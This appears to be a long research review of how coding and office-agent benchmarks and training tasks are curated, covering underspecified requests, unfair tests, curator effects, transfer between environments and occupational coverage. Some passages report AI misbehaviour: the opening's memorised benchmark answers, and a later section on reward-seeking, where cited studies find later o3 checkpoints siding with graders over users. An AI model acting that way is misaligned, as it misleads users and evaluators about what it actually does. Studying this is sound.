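OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for but the project added in a later release. When a test requires a detail that the issue omits, remembering the real fix is one of the few ways to pass.

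OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. This benchmark has 731 public tasks. It adds human-written requirements to each issue, along with descriptions of any new functions, so that agents know what the tests expect. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated check of the whole set flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate is for the full set, unlike the 59.4%, although the reviewers didn't examine the tasks that the automated check had cleared.

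Other coding benchmarks also leave out requirements. *TestJack* (2026) classifies the instructions for 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE as underspecified.

### How people ask for code

The audits checked whether a test was fair given the issue, but not whether issues resemble what people type to an agent. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares issues with prompts from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents.

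The researchers took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept those that asked for new code or for help with a bug. After removing text that users hadn't written themselves, they had 718 prompts. They compared these with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A language model labelled the information in each request, such as the problem itself, the behaviour the user wanted, or the steps to reproduce a bug.

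Of the real prompts, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor additions such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The real prompts were also much more casual. Kim and colleagues illustrate their style with examples such as "this crashes on empty input—fix it."

| Information | Real prompts that include it | Benchmark problems that include it | Average fall in success without it |
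|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% | No clear effect |
| Software environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% | No clear effect |
| Motivation (new features) | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points |

To measure the effects in the last column, Kim and colleagues used 381 benchmark problems that contained every type of information. They sorted each problem's original sentences by type so that they could leave out one type at a time. They also had a language model rewrite the requests in a casual style. The code and the hidden tests stayed the same.

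When the requests had the same mix of information as real prompts, all seven models solved fewer problems. Their solve rates fell by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, with an average of 6.4. The fall was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7). The ranking of models also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second.

Four of the models were also used in the tests of individual types of information. Leaving out the desired behaviour significantly reduced success for all four. Leaving out the motivation for a new feature had a less consistent effect, lowering one model's success by 7.1 points and the others' by between 1.8 and 2.8. Casual style by itself made little difference. Success on bug fixes didn't change on average, success on new features fell by 1.8 points, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. So a curator who removes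 requests just because they are badly written is probably removing tasks that agents could handle.

The 6.4-point fall reflects both misunderstood requests and the kind of unfair grading that OpenAI's reviewers were trying to remove, because Kim and colleagues cut information from the requests but kept tests that might depend on it. For example, the original issue might say that empty input should produce an empty list, while the shortened one says only that the program crashes. An agent that makes the program show a helpful error message has arguably done what the user asked, but it fails the test. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how often a real user would have been unhappy with the result.

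The 88% figure also has limits. Real prompts averaged 1,427 characters, not much less than the 1,672 to 2,776 in conventional coding benchmarks, so many "bare" problem statements must be fairly long. Kim and colleagues also removed 523 prompts that Claude Code had written in its planning mode. This was right for a study of how people write, but agents still have to carry out such plans. If all 523 were detailed, sparse requests would make up about half of the prompts that agents received, rather than 88%. The prompts also come only from developers who agreed to record their sessions, and people who can't program might leave out more, or different things.

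The comparison also does not show how much of the gap OpenAI's filter caused. GitHub issues are public documents, often written to a template, and SWE-bench Pro has additional requirements that no user wrote, so most of the gap could have existed before the 93 developers reviewed any problems. Applying the same labels to the roughly 1,160 problems that OpenAI removed would help to isolate the filter's effect, and the ratings needed to identify those problems are public.

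### Should curators delete vague requests?

The choice matters more now that developers have adapted the filter for training sets. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a model on OpenAI's human ratings and used it to label 21,336 training tasks for clarity and fair tests. The model agreed with people about clarity 79% of the time, about the same as if it had given every issue the more common label. Users of the collection can decide whether to filter by these labels.

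In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) went further and removed tasks. They turned OpenAI's instructions for reviewers into a prompt for three language models, and kept an issue only if all three found it clear enough. This cut the number of tasks from 41,349 to 33,049. They have not yet compared training on the filtered and unfiltered tasks.

The best argument for removing badly graded tasks comes from a training experiment in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built like SWE-bench. For each test suspected of being unfair, AI agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and checked whether the test rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes.

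One task's issue asks for a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't give the wording, and its test requires the exact sentence that the project's developers chose. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two used the required sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Failed attempts get negative weights, so training made these four reasonable solutions less likely. This is worse than random noise because it consistently rewards guessing what the developers wrote.

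Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Over three runs of each, the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not produce a similar gain, because those tasks had contributed almost nothing to training. Scores from individual runs overlapped between the two sets on each benchmark, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

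This is good evidence for checking tests, but weaker evidence for deleting vague requests. Zhang and colleagues had already excluded issues rated underspecified from both sets, so they didn't test the effect of removing them. They also measured success on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where people have screened the requests or added details. An agent could improve on both benchmarks while getting no better, or even worse, at requests like "this crashes on empty input".

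If developers delete vague requests from the training tasks, an agent gets little practice at working out what a user probably wants, reading the surrounding code for clues, or noticing when it should ask. A benchmark of clear requests can't measure the resulting loss of skill. If most people write sparse requests, agents need these skills every day. Training on clear tasks may partly teach them, and RealSWE's models still solved most of the problems when given less information than they had before. But none of these studies trained one agent with vague requests and another without them, so the size of the loss is unknown.

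### Rewriting, asking and fairer tests

Developers can add missing information to a task instead of deleting it. Zhang and colleagues did this by appending requirements to issues without revealing the solution. Adding a single sentence to one task raised its passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. However, their audit accepted only 184 of the 588 repairs they attempted, fewer than a third.

Reviewers can do better with enough time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. When they reworded a task, a second engineer who had seen neither the original nor its solution had to solve it from the new text alone. This comes closer to a cognitive interview than OpenAI's ratings did, although a professional engineer is not a typical user. Across the whole project, the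 team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks, many by fixing only the grading software, and discarded 89. It kept 88% of the tasks, compared with 32% for OpenAI's 2024 filter.

Adding missing details to a short request keeps the task but changes how the user asked for it. If the instruction specifies the exact value to return for empty input, for example, the agent no longer has to work out what the user would want. A developer could keep both versions, but the short one would still need a test that doesn't depend on the added details.

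Another option is to let the agent ask for missing information. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from SWE-bench Verified issues, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask questions before the agent began work. With its help, the agent's success rate on a related set of shortened issues was 36.8%, which is 88% of its rate with the full text. The model asked three questions per task on average, while GPT-5 asked about five to achieve the same success rate.

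*Asking What Matters* seems to conflict with RealSWE about what to ask. It found that information about the error was most strongly associated with success, ahead of the expected behaviour. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues, in RealSWE, counted the observed failure as part of the problem statement and never removed it. An agent probably needs to know first what went wrong, and then what should happen instead. The estimates in *Asking What Matters* are also too imprecise for a firm ranking.

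In that experiment, a language model with access to the full issue played the user. Real users may not know the answer to an agent's question, may give a wrong one, or may have turned to an agent because they didn't want to think about the details. Still, a simulated user lets a developer keep a vague request in the training set and have a definite result to grade. The agent also learns that it should sometimes ask questions.

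Finally, developers can make the tests fairer. In one SWE-bench Verified issue, a Django date widget crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0". An agent could also prevent the crash by returning whatever the user typed, as the widget does for other impossible dates, but the test would reject that fix. A test that checked only for the crash would accept both fixes.

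Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen tests in this way on the tasks that both judges had flagged. They then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from leading agents, and 61% passed. Some of those may be wrong solutions that the looser tests let through, since 29% of failed solutions also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Zhang and colleagues found that even without loosening, about a quarter of passing solutions broke something that the original code did correctly.

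Fairer tests are most useful when a request has several acceptable results that a program can recognise. They don't help much with a request like "make this page look better", where acceptable results have little in common. Trained reviewers can grade such work as a whole, as they do for GDPval, but OpenAI calls that approach "resource-intensive", and reinforcement learning may need thousands of grades for every update. Developers will probably keep deleting many such requests, however often people make them.

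## Experiments that change the curator or the training tasks

OpenAI ran its filter once, so its records can't show which problems a different group of reviewers would have kept. Researchers have to give several curators the same material and compare the results to find out how much depends on the curator. Hua and Lian (2026) did this in *WorkWorlds* with the files an agent works with, but they tested existing agents rather than training new ones.

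### Two experts and one company's files

Hua and Lian built a simulated company, PharmaCo, from records donated by a real pharmaceutical company, which they rewrote to hide its identity. Each of six employees can see different material, as in a real workplace. Those in quality control and manufacturing science can each see 775 files. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. For each task, each expert picked the files an agent would need, without adding, renaming or summarising anything. They typically picked nine, or about 1% of what the employee could see.

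Three agents (Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) attempted every task four times with all the employee's files and twice with each expert's selection, for 192 runs in total. A language model graded the results on 72 criteria. Human experts checked a sample of its grades and agreed with 93.8% of them.

| | All the employee's files | An expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
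| Criteria for which the agent opened the evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed once it had opened the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The agents passed 8.7 percentage points more criteria with the experts' selections. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points.

The difference comes from finding the evidence, since agents that had opened the right documents did about equally well in both conditions. Agents with all the files passed only 23.2% of the criteria whose evidence they never opened. If they had found the evidence as often as agents with an expert's selection did, and had otherwise performed as before, their pass rate would have been

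$$0.9045 \times 0.842 + 0.0955 \times 0.232 = 0.784.$$

That is slightly above the unadjusted 76.9% that agents actually achieved with the experts' selections. The calculation assumes that the evidence agents missed would have been as easy to use as the evidence they found, which may be a little optimistic.

A user who attaches the right nine files will therefore probably get better results than one who points the agent at a shared drive. Training tasks with neat folders would also give an agent little practice at searching. Some agents need that practice more than others. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had all the files, but by only 7.7 when both had the experts' selections.

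In one of the eight tasks, which involved defending a validation study, the experts' selections lowered agents' pass rate by 13.0 points, even though agents found the listed evidence equally often in both conditions. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that agents needed to make sense of the evidence. Specialists might not notice that these records are missing, because they already know what the records say. This would be an instance of the curse of knowledge, though one task is weak evidence for it.

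Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian note that this is a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents, and argue that benchmarks should test the effect of changing the person who assembles the files. But much or all of the 6.6 points could be chance, because each selection got only six runs per task. The largest gap, 13.3 points, was in a task about shelf life for which both experts had picked the same seven files. If we treat every grade as an independent draw at the task's average pass rate, chance would produce an average gap of about 6.6 points. This estimate is rough because grades within a run tend to rise and fall together, which makes chance gaps larger, and some criteria are consistently easier than others, which makes those gaps smaller.

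A mistake that Hua and Lian caught before the runs is clearer evidence that the choice of curator matters. In a task about answering a regulator, one expert's selection left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on. If they had missed the mistake, the task would have been nearly impossible with that expert's files but feasible with the other expert's.

The experts mostly agreed, and picked identical files for three of the eight tasks. Their shared habit of picking very few files affected scores more reliably than any of their differences did. The comparison with all the files revealed this habit, which a second expert from the same industry would not have done.

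Other companies may give different results. PharmaCo has many long documents, which make searching harder, and nobody edited files or sent messages while an agent worked. The study cost about $18,000, mostly for the experts' time, so Hua and Lian could afford to include only one company.

### Can curators tell which data helps?

Curators who choose training tasks also have to predict what will improve the model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar kind of judgement at an earlier stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text from web pages. They compared filters by applying each to the same pool of documents, training identical models on the results, and giving every model the same tests.

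Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training. The instructions linked to a list of the tests that the models would face. Three people labelled each document, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The researchers used the majority vote as the human label.

The filter that agreed best with these verdicts was AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be helpful. Given one document that people had approved and one they had rejected, it ranked the approved one higher about 82% of the time. A model trained on the documents it selected scored about 28.5 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Several simple classifiers of a type called fastText agreed with people only about 73% of the time, but models trained on their selections scored above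 31. The fastText classifiers that led to the best and worst scores agreed with people about equally often.

A fastText filter learns to recognise good documents from examples, so the curator's choice of examples shapes what it keeps. In a test with larger models, a mixture of instructions with model answers and popular posts from a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" led to a score of 41.0, while Wikipedia, a seemingly safe choice, led to 35.7. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources to the filtered web pages also lowered scores slightly.

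Li and colleagues suggest that human curators may choose documents that are too alike. They didn't test this, but it would fit Messick's distinction between relevant items and a representative set.

The experiment is only limited evidence against human judgement, because nobody trained a model on documents that people had chosen. The 499 documents were far too few for that. The experiment instead compared filters that agree with people to different degrees, and AskLLM may have done poorly for reasons unrelated to that agreement. In a separate comparison, AskLLM did slightly better than no quality filter on the main set of tests (28.6 against 27.5), though not on a wider set.

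Web documents also differ from agent tasks in that a dull web page wastes only a little computing, while a task with an unfair test penalises correct work. People can often check for unfair tests without guessing what a model will learn. Zhang and colleagues' audited coding tasks, for example, produced somewhat better agents than the originals. Judgement may be reliable for finding faults in individual tasks but poor for predicting which sound tasks will help most.

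An experiment on a different stage of training also found that experts have trouble predicting what will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery in a language model. AI agents worked on the same problem, and their best methods did better than the researchers'. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

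Choosing data was only part of the work, so the experiment can't show whether the researchers chose poor data or used it badly. The agents could also train a model, measure the result and try again. Their success may be stronger evidence that measurement helps than that expertise doesn't. A curator who could train a small model on each candidate set might do much better than one who only reads the tasks.

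### Does narrow training make narrow agents?

If practice on one kind of task helped with every other kind, a skewed training set would do little harm. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested this at Meta by training an agent in one environment and testing it in others. They used four text-based environments:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent looks for a product that matches a request
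- ALFWorld, a house where it does jobs such as slicing an apple
- SciWorld, a laboratory where it carries out experiments
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate example attempts from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in one environment for 150 updates, and repeated each experiment three times.

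| Trained in | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop | Success in Sokoban | Success in SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

The agent improved greatly in the environment where it trained and got worse in all the others. Some of the drops may be noise. The starting model's scores seem to be based on 128 attempts each. If so, each score could easily be off by three or four points, and an error in one would affect all three comparisons in its column. But some drops were much larger in similar experiments on a version of the model without the imitation stage. For example, training in ALFWorld cut success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

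The earlier calculation of how much a filter harms clerks assumed that $t$, the transfer from programmers' tasks to clerks' tasks, was at least 0. In Liu and colleagues' table, the equivalent figure ranges from −0.03 to −0.40 and averages about −0.15. If $t$ is −0.15, filtering cuts the clerks' gain by about three-quarters, from 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.31 with the pool's mix to 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.08 with the filtered mix.

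This is close to a worst case. A real training set mixes many kinds of task, and even a few clerical ones may prevent much of the forgetting. Programming and clerical work also have more in common than a box puzzle and an online shop do. Liu and colleagues trained in only one environment at a time, so their results don't show how quickly the damage shrinks as a developer adds more environments.

The table also gives curators a reason to be cautious about favouring realistic tasks. SciWorld requires many of the same kinds of action as ALFWorld, but in a laboratory. Yet the agent trained in ALFWorld did worse in SciWorld than the one trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle. Overall, agents trained in ALFWorld kept the least of their ability in other environments.

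Liu and colleagues think two other properties matter more. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. The other is how much planning a task needs, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban need the most steps, and training on them gave the best results in other environments, while ALFWorld has the shortest descriptions. But many explanations could fit results from only four environments, and they call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

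They tested one of the two explanations by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall in the house, to what the agent read in about half of its training attempts. Success in the other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons and fell in three. The largest improvement for the model in the table was in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, from 17.0% to 25.8%.

The extra detail slightly reduced the gain in one case. An agent trained in ALFWorld gained 56.6 points there instead of 60.6. Liu and colleagues also found that too much added text makes tasks too hard to learn. It's unclear why the method works. The agent may learn to pick out what matters, or the variety may only stop it from memorising one format. One suggested addition to the house is a monitor showing a page from WebShop, which would also give the agent some direct exposure to the shop.

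If the benefit carries over to office work, a curator who tidies the files in every task may be removing something useful. PharmaCo's 775 files would suit a test of this, because an agent could train with either a small selection or all of them.

### Which skills survive

The imitation stage had a more worrying effect on Sokoban, the only environment without example attempts. Without that stage, training in WebShop left success in Sokoban almost unchanged, at 12.5% before and 12.8% after. With it, success fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The imitation stage had the opposite effect on WebShop, which the examples did cover. Training in Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% without the stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it.

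So a gap in the examples at one stage can make a skill more fragile at the next. If a developer's early examples and later training both cover programming but not clerical work, the agent may serve clerks worse because it learns less clerical skill at first and then loses more of it. Preventing this may take little effort, though, because the ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own attempts, which Liu and colleagues hadn't filtered for success.

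Written reasoning also seems to protect skills. When Liu and colleagues trained the agent in ALFWorld without step-by-step reasoning, its success in WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it could reason. But agents trained in WebShop did slightly better at Sokoban without reasoning. For the model without the imitation stage, turning reasoning off also raised success in ALFWorld itself from 73.0% to 77.0%. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld would therefore have turned reasoning off, even though this did far more damage to performance in WebShop.

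There is also evidence that some training transfers widely. Foody reported that training on 1,800 professional tasks improved results on other tests. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from fields including health and education. The model improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including in fields outside its training.

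In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main result with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects with other models. They suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

These studies are compatible with Liu and colleagues' because they measured different things. Being honest about a mistake is much the same habit in a hospital as in a school, but knowing how to handle a disputed invoice is of little use in either. An agent may therefore be as honest and careful with users whose work is missing from the training set as with anyone else, but less competent at the tasks they give it.

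### What varied training favours

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also helps explain which habits spread during training. Its main term has the same form as the earlier expression for a filter's effect on an average, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)/E[r]$, with $r$ as the number of offspring instead of the retention rate. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. In a toy example where reward depends only on the quality of an action, training makes a trait with no effect on reward more common if the trait tends to appear in better actions. The trait becomes rarer if it tends to appear in worse actions, and training can't change it if no action shows it.

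A skewed mix of tasks could harm clerks even when every task is sound. Suppose an agent writes a script in half of its attempts, and that doing so raises its success rate from 60% to 80% on programmers' tasks but lowers it from 60% to 40% on clerks' tasks. With the original pool of 60% programmers' tasks, scripts have an average advantage of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 percentage points. After a filter raises the programmers' share to 80%, the advantage is 12 points, so training pushes the agent towards scripts three times as strongly. If the mix matched a target population with 60% clerks, training would discourage scripts.

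An agent that can tell the two kinds of request apart could learn a different habit for each, which would reduce the harm. A capable model can probably tell them apart when the request or files make the setting clear, but short requests often don't mention it. The toy example can't show how often an agent would learn separate habits, because it stores a separate probability for each action and nothing it learns about one request affects another.

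A wider mix of tasks may have its own drawback. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts the grader will score highly, even if the user wants something else.

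This is partly because a trick that works in only one environment gets less practice as the number of environments grows. If a developer splits 10,000 attempts evenly among ten environments, such a trick gets at most 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most ten. A strategy that works everywhere can get all 10,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

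Evidence from real models is mixed, and much of it concerns whether reward-seeking grows during training at all, rather than whether variety increases it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on an open model, Olmo 3, and found no such effect.

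The counting argument applies equally to useful general habits, such as reading a file before changing it or asking when a request is unclear, so variety in the training tasks seems worth having. But variety also makes accurate grading more important. If many graders reward the wrong thing in a similar way, adding more kinds of work will give the agent more practice at exploiting that fault.

### The missing experiment

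Hua and Lian changed the curator but not the training. Liu and colleagues changed the training environment, but no curator had filtered the tasks, and the tests did not come from groups of users. Li and colleagues linked filters to the models trained on the filtered data, but they filtered only web documents and used only general tests. None of these studies tested how one curator's choices affect, through training, how well an agent serves different users.

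A direct test would start with a large pool of tasks, each labelled with the occupation it came from, such as programmer, clerk or nurse. Perhaps ten curators would each filter the whole pool under the same instructions and keep the same number of tasks. Some should be engineers and others should come from the occupations in the pool, because ten engineers might share blind spots. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each curator's set, with the same number of updates and attempts.

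The comparison needs a random set of the same size. *PRIOR* (2026), which studies how models keep or lose the habit of using tools, has a good example. It compares a filtered set of demonstrations with a random set from the same pool, matched on the number of examples of each type and the amount of text the model learns from.

An additional random set for each curator would separate two effects of judgement. It would contain the same share of each group's tasks as the curator's set, but chance would decide which tasks within each group. If $S$ is a trained model's success rate with one group of users, then

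$$S_{\text{curator}} - S_{\text{random}} = (S_{\text{curator}} - S_{\text{same mix}}) + (S_{\text{same mix}} - S_{\text{random}}).$$

The last bracket is the effect of changing the mix, which a developer could correct by weighting the tasks by group. The other is the effect of choosing certain tasks within each group, which this weighting wouldn't correct.

The researchers should also apply the same difficulty filter to every set of tasks and record which tasks it removes. Otherwise, the filter's effects could hide a curator's influence or be mistaken for it.

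Users from every group would supply the test tasks, ideally from requests they had already made, and no curator would filter them. The tests should include vague requests, like most of the real coding prompts in RealSWE. People from the same occupation as the user would have to grade much of the work. If the researchers kept only the requests that a program can score, they would repeat one of the filters they were studying.

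The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 1,000 test attempts per group and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, before counting random variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues' audit of coding tasks improved scores by only two or three points, and a curator's effect could easily be that small. Averaging over ten curators, each with a separate control, would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points. Training on each set at least twice would show whether results differ more between curators' sets than between runs on the same set. The same check would have helped in interpreting the 6.6-point gap in WorkWorlds.

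The experiment would take 44 training runs: two on each curator's set, two on each set with the same mix, and four on random sets. At $500,000 each, the figure Foody gave for training GLM 4.7, they would cost $22 million. Smaller models would be far cheaper, and there is some evidence that their results carry over to larger ones. In DataComp-LM, models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained on ten datasets, and their scores correlated at 0.956 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the same datasets. But those datasets were web documents, and a small agent may fail so many office tasks that differences between curators don't show up.

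If agents trained on the curators' sets with the fewest clerical tasks served clerks worst, and an agent trained on a random set with the same mix of tasks did equally badly, that would be good evidence that the skew itself causes unequal service. If all the agents served clerks about equally well, training would transfer between tasks broadly enough to make the curator's taste much less important. The result would apply only to the groups tested, and researchers couldn't simply borrow tasks from existing collections, which cover some occupations far more heavily than others.

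## Audits of whose work agent tasks cover

Outsiders can't count the tasks in most private training sets, but they can read public benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, nearly all done on a computer, such as repairing code and planning trips.

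### Matching tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues arranged O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations, into two trees. The domain tree has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which branch into occupations and then tasks. The skill tree ends in 41 activities that many jobs share, such as "Getting Information". They gave GPT-5, a language model, each benchmark instruction with a list of the branches and had it label the instruction with every branch that applied.

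The coverage of a set of tasks $\mathcal{E}$ on a tree $T$ is

$$c(\mathcal{E},T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|P(T)|},$$

where $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of different branches that the tasks touch and $P(T)$ is the set of all branches. Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. The first figure corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families. SWE-bench covers three families, and no benchmark covers more than 11.

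Coverage counts a branch once, however many tasks touch it. A set of 999 programming tasks and one legal task has the same coverage of job families as a set with 500 of each. To look for skew, Wang and colleagues therefore also counted the tasks in each domain. Computing and mathematics dominate, although by their figures only 7.6% of US workers have jobs in that family. Other kinds of work that people mostly do on computers hardly appear:

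| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe two human checks of the mapping. In one, two annotators and the model agreed on about 90% of 90 sampled examples. In the other, three graduate students graded up to 20 examples from each benchmark and accepted 92% of the domain labels and 93% of the skill labels. The students saw the model's answer before judging it, which probably raised agreement. Errors of this size could badly distort a category as small as legal work, though they hardly matter for one as large as computing.

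Some tasks fit more than one label. Wang and colleagues give the example of building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as computing. A program that schedules nurses' shifts is similar, because a programmer writes it but a hospital benefits. Counting tasks by occupation may therefore understate what other fields gain from programming benchmarks.

The percentages also depend on how Wang and colleagues sampled. To save money, they mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, drawing from each large benchmark until further batches added little coverage. This preserves the variety of the tasks but not their proportions. Three benchmarks (WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench) supply 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample. Reducing their share may be an improvement, since one program can generate thousands of near-identical shopping requests. But the sample gives SWE-bench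 about the same weight as benchmarks that few developers use, so it may understate how much attention programming gets.

The 88% figure for management probably overstates what an agent could do. A language model labelled each O\*NET task as either digital or physical, and settling a dispute between colleagues does not clearly fit either label. The 0.3% figure for legal work is less striking than it looks, because legal work employs far fewer people than management.

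Wang and colleagues also report that benchmarks concentrate on two activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when they weight each job by how much the activity matters in it. The average share across all 41 activities is 2.4%, so neither share is unusually small. The better evidence of a gap is that benchmarks barely cover "Interacting with Others", one of the four broadest categories of work.

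### Other targets than employment

The audit covers benchmarks, and private training sets may cover a wider or narrower range of work. Foody describes customers who want to top a leaderboard, which suggests that training sets copy the benchmarks' mix of tasks. But Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing demand for office workflows. All but one of the 43 benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so developers may have broadened their training tasks since.

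Employment is also only one possible target population. A developer might instead want to serve the people who already use its agent. Anthropic (2026) gives figures for this in the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude:

| Measure | Computing and mathematics | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Largest share | 1.4% |
| US employment (Anthropic) | 4% | 7% |
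| Claude use (Anthropic) | About 30% | 4% |
| Respondents to Anthropic's survey of users | About 30% | 23% |

Management's share of agent tasks is 5.6 percentage points below its share of employment, but only 2.6 points below its share of Claude use. Computing is also much less overrepresented relative to Claude use than relative to employment. Anthropic's figure for computing's share of employment is about half of Wang and colleagues' 7.6%, though both draw on US labour statistics. One possible reason is that O\*NET splits some computing jobs more finely than the employment statistics do, so a mapping between them could count the same workers twice. Using Anthropic's lower figure makes the gap between computing's share of agent tasks and its share of employment even larger.

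The last two rows differ because managers also ask for help with work other than managing. Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. The survey covered only Claude users and excluded infrequent ones, so it doesn't show what managers in general would want. Still, a developer who counted only management tasks would miss much of what managers use an agent for.

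Matching training tasks to current use can also preserve gaps in whose work an agent handles well. If clerks try an agent, get poor results and leave, the logs will contain few clerical requests. A developer who copied the mix of tasks in the logs would then include few clerical tasks, and the training set would still appear representative of the agent's users.

Wang and colleagues attribute the benchmarks' emphasis on programming to "methodological convenience", which includes ease of grading. But they infer this motive from the pattern and didn't ask benchmark makers why they chose those tasks. Benchmark makers tend to know programming well, so choosing tasks by personal intuition could produce much the same pattern.

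Work that is easy to grade but unfamiliar to engineers, such as reconciling a ledger, would help separate the two explanations. If benchmark makers neglected such work as much as they neglect management, convenience alone couldn't explain the neglect.

### What workers want agents to do

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do tasks from their own jobs if it could do them completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before rating each task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current agents could do each task.

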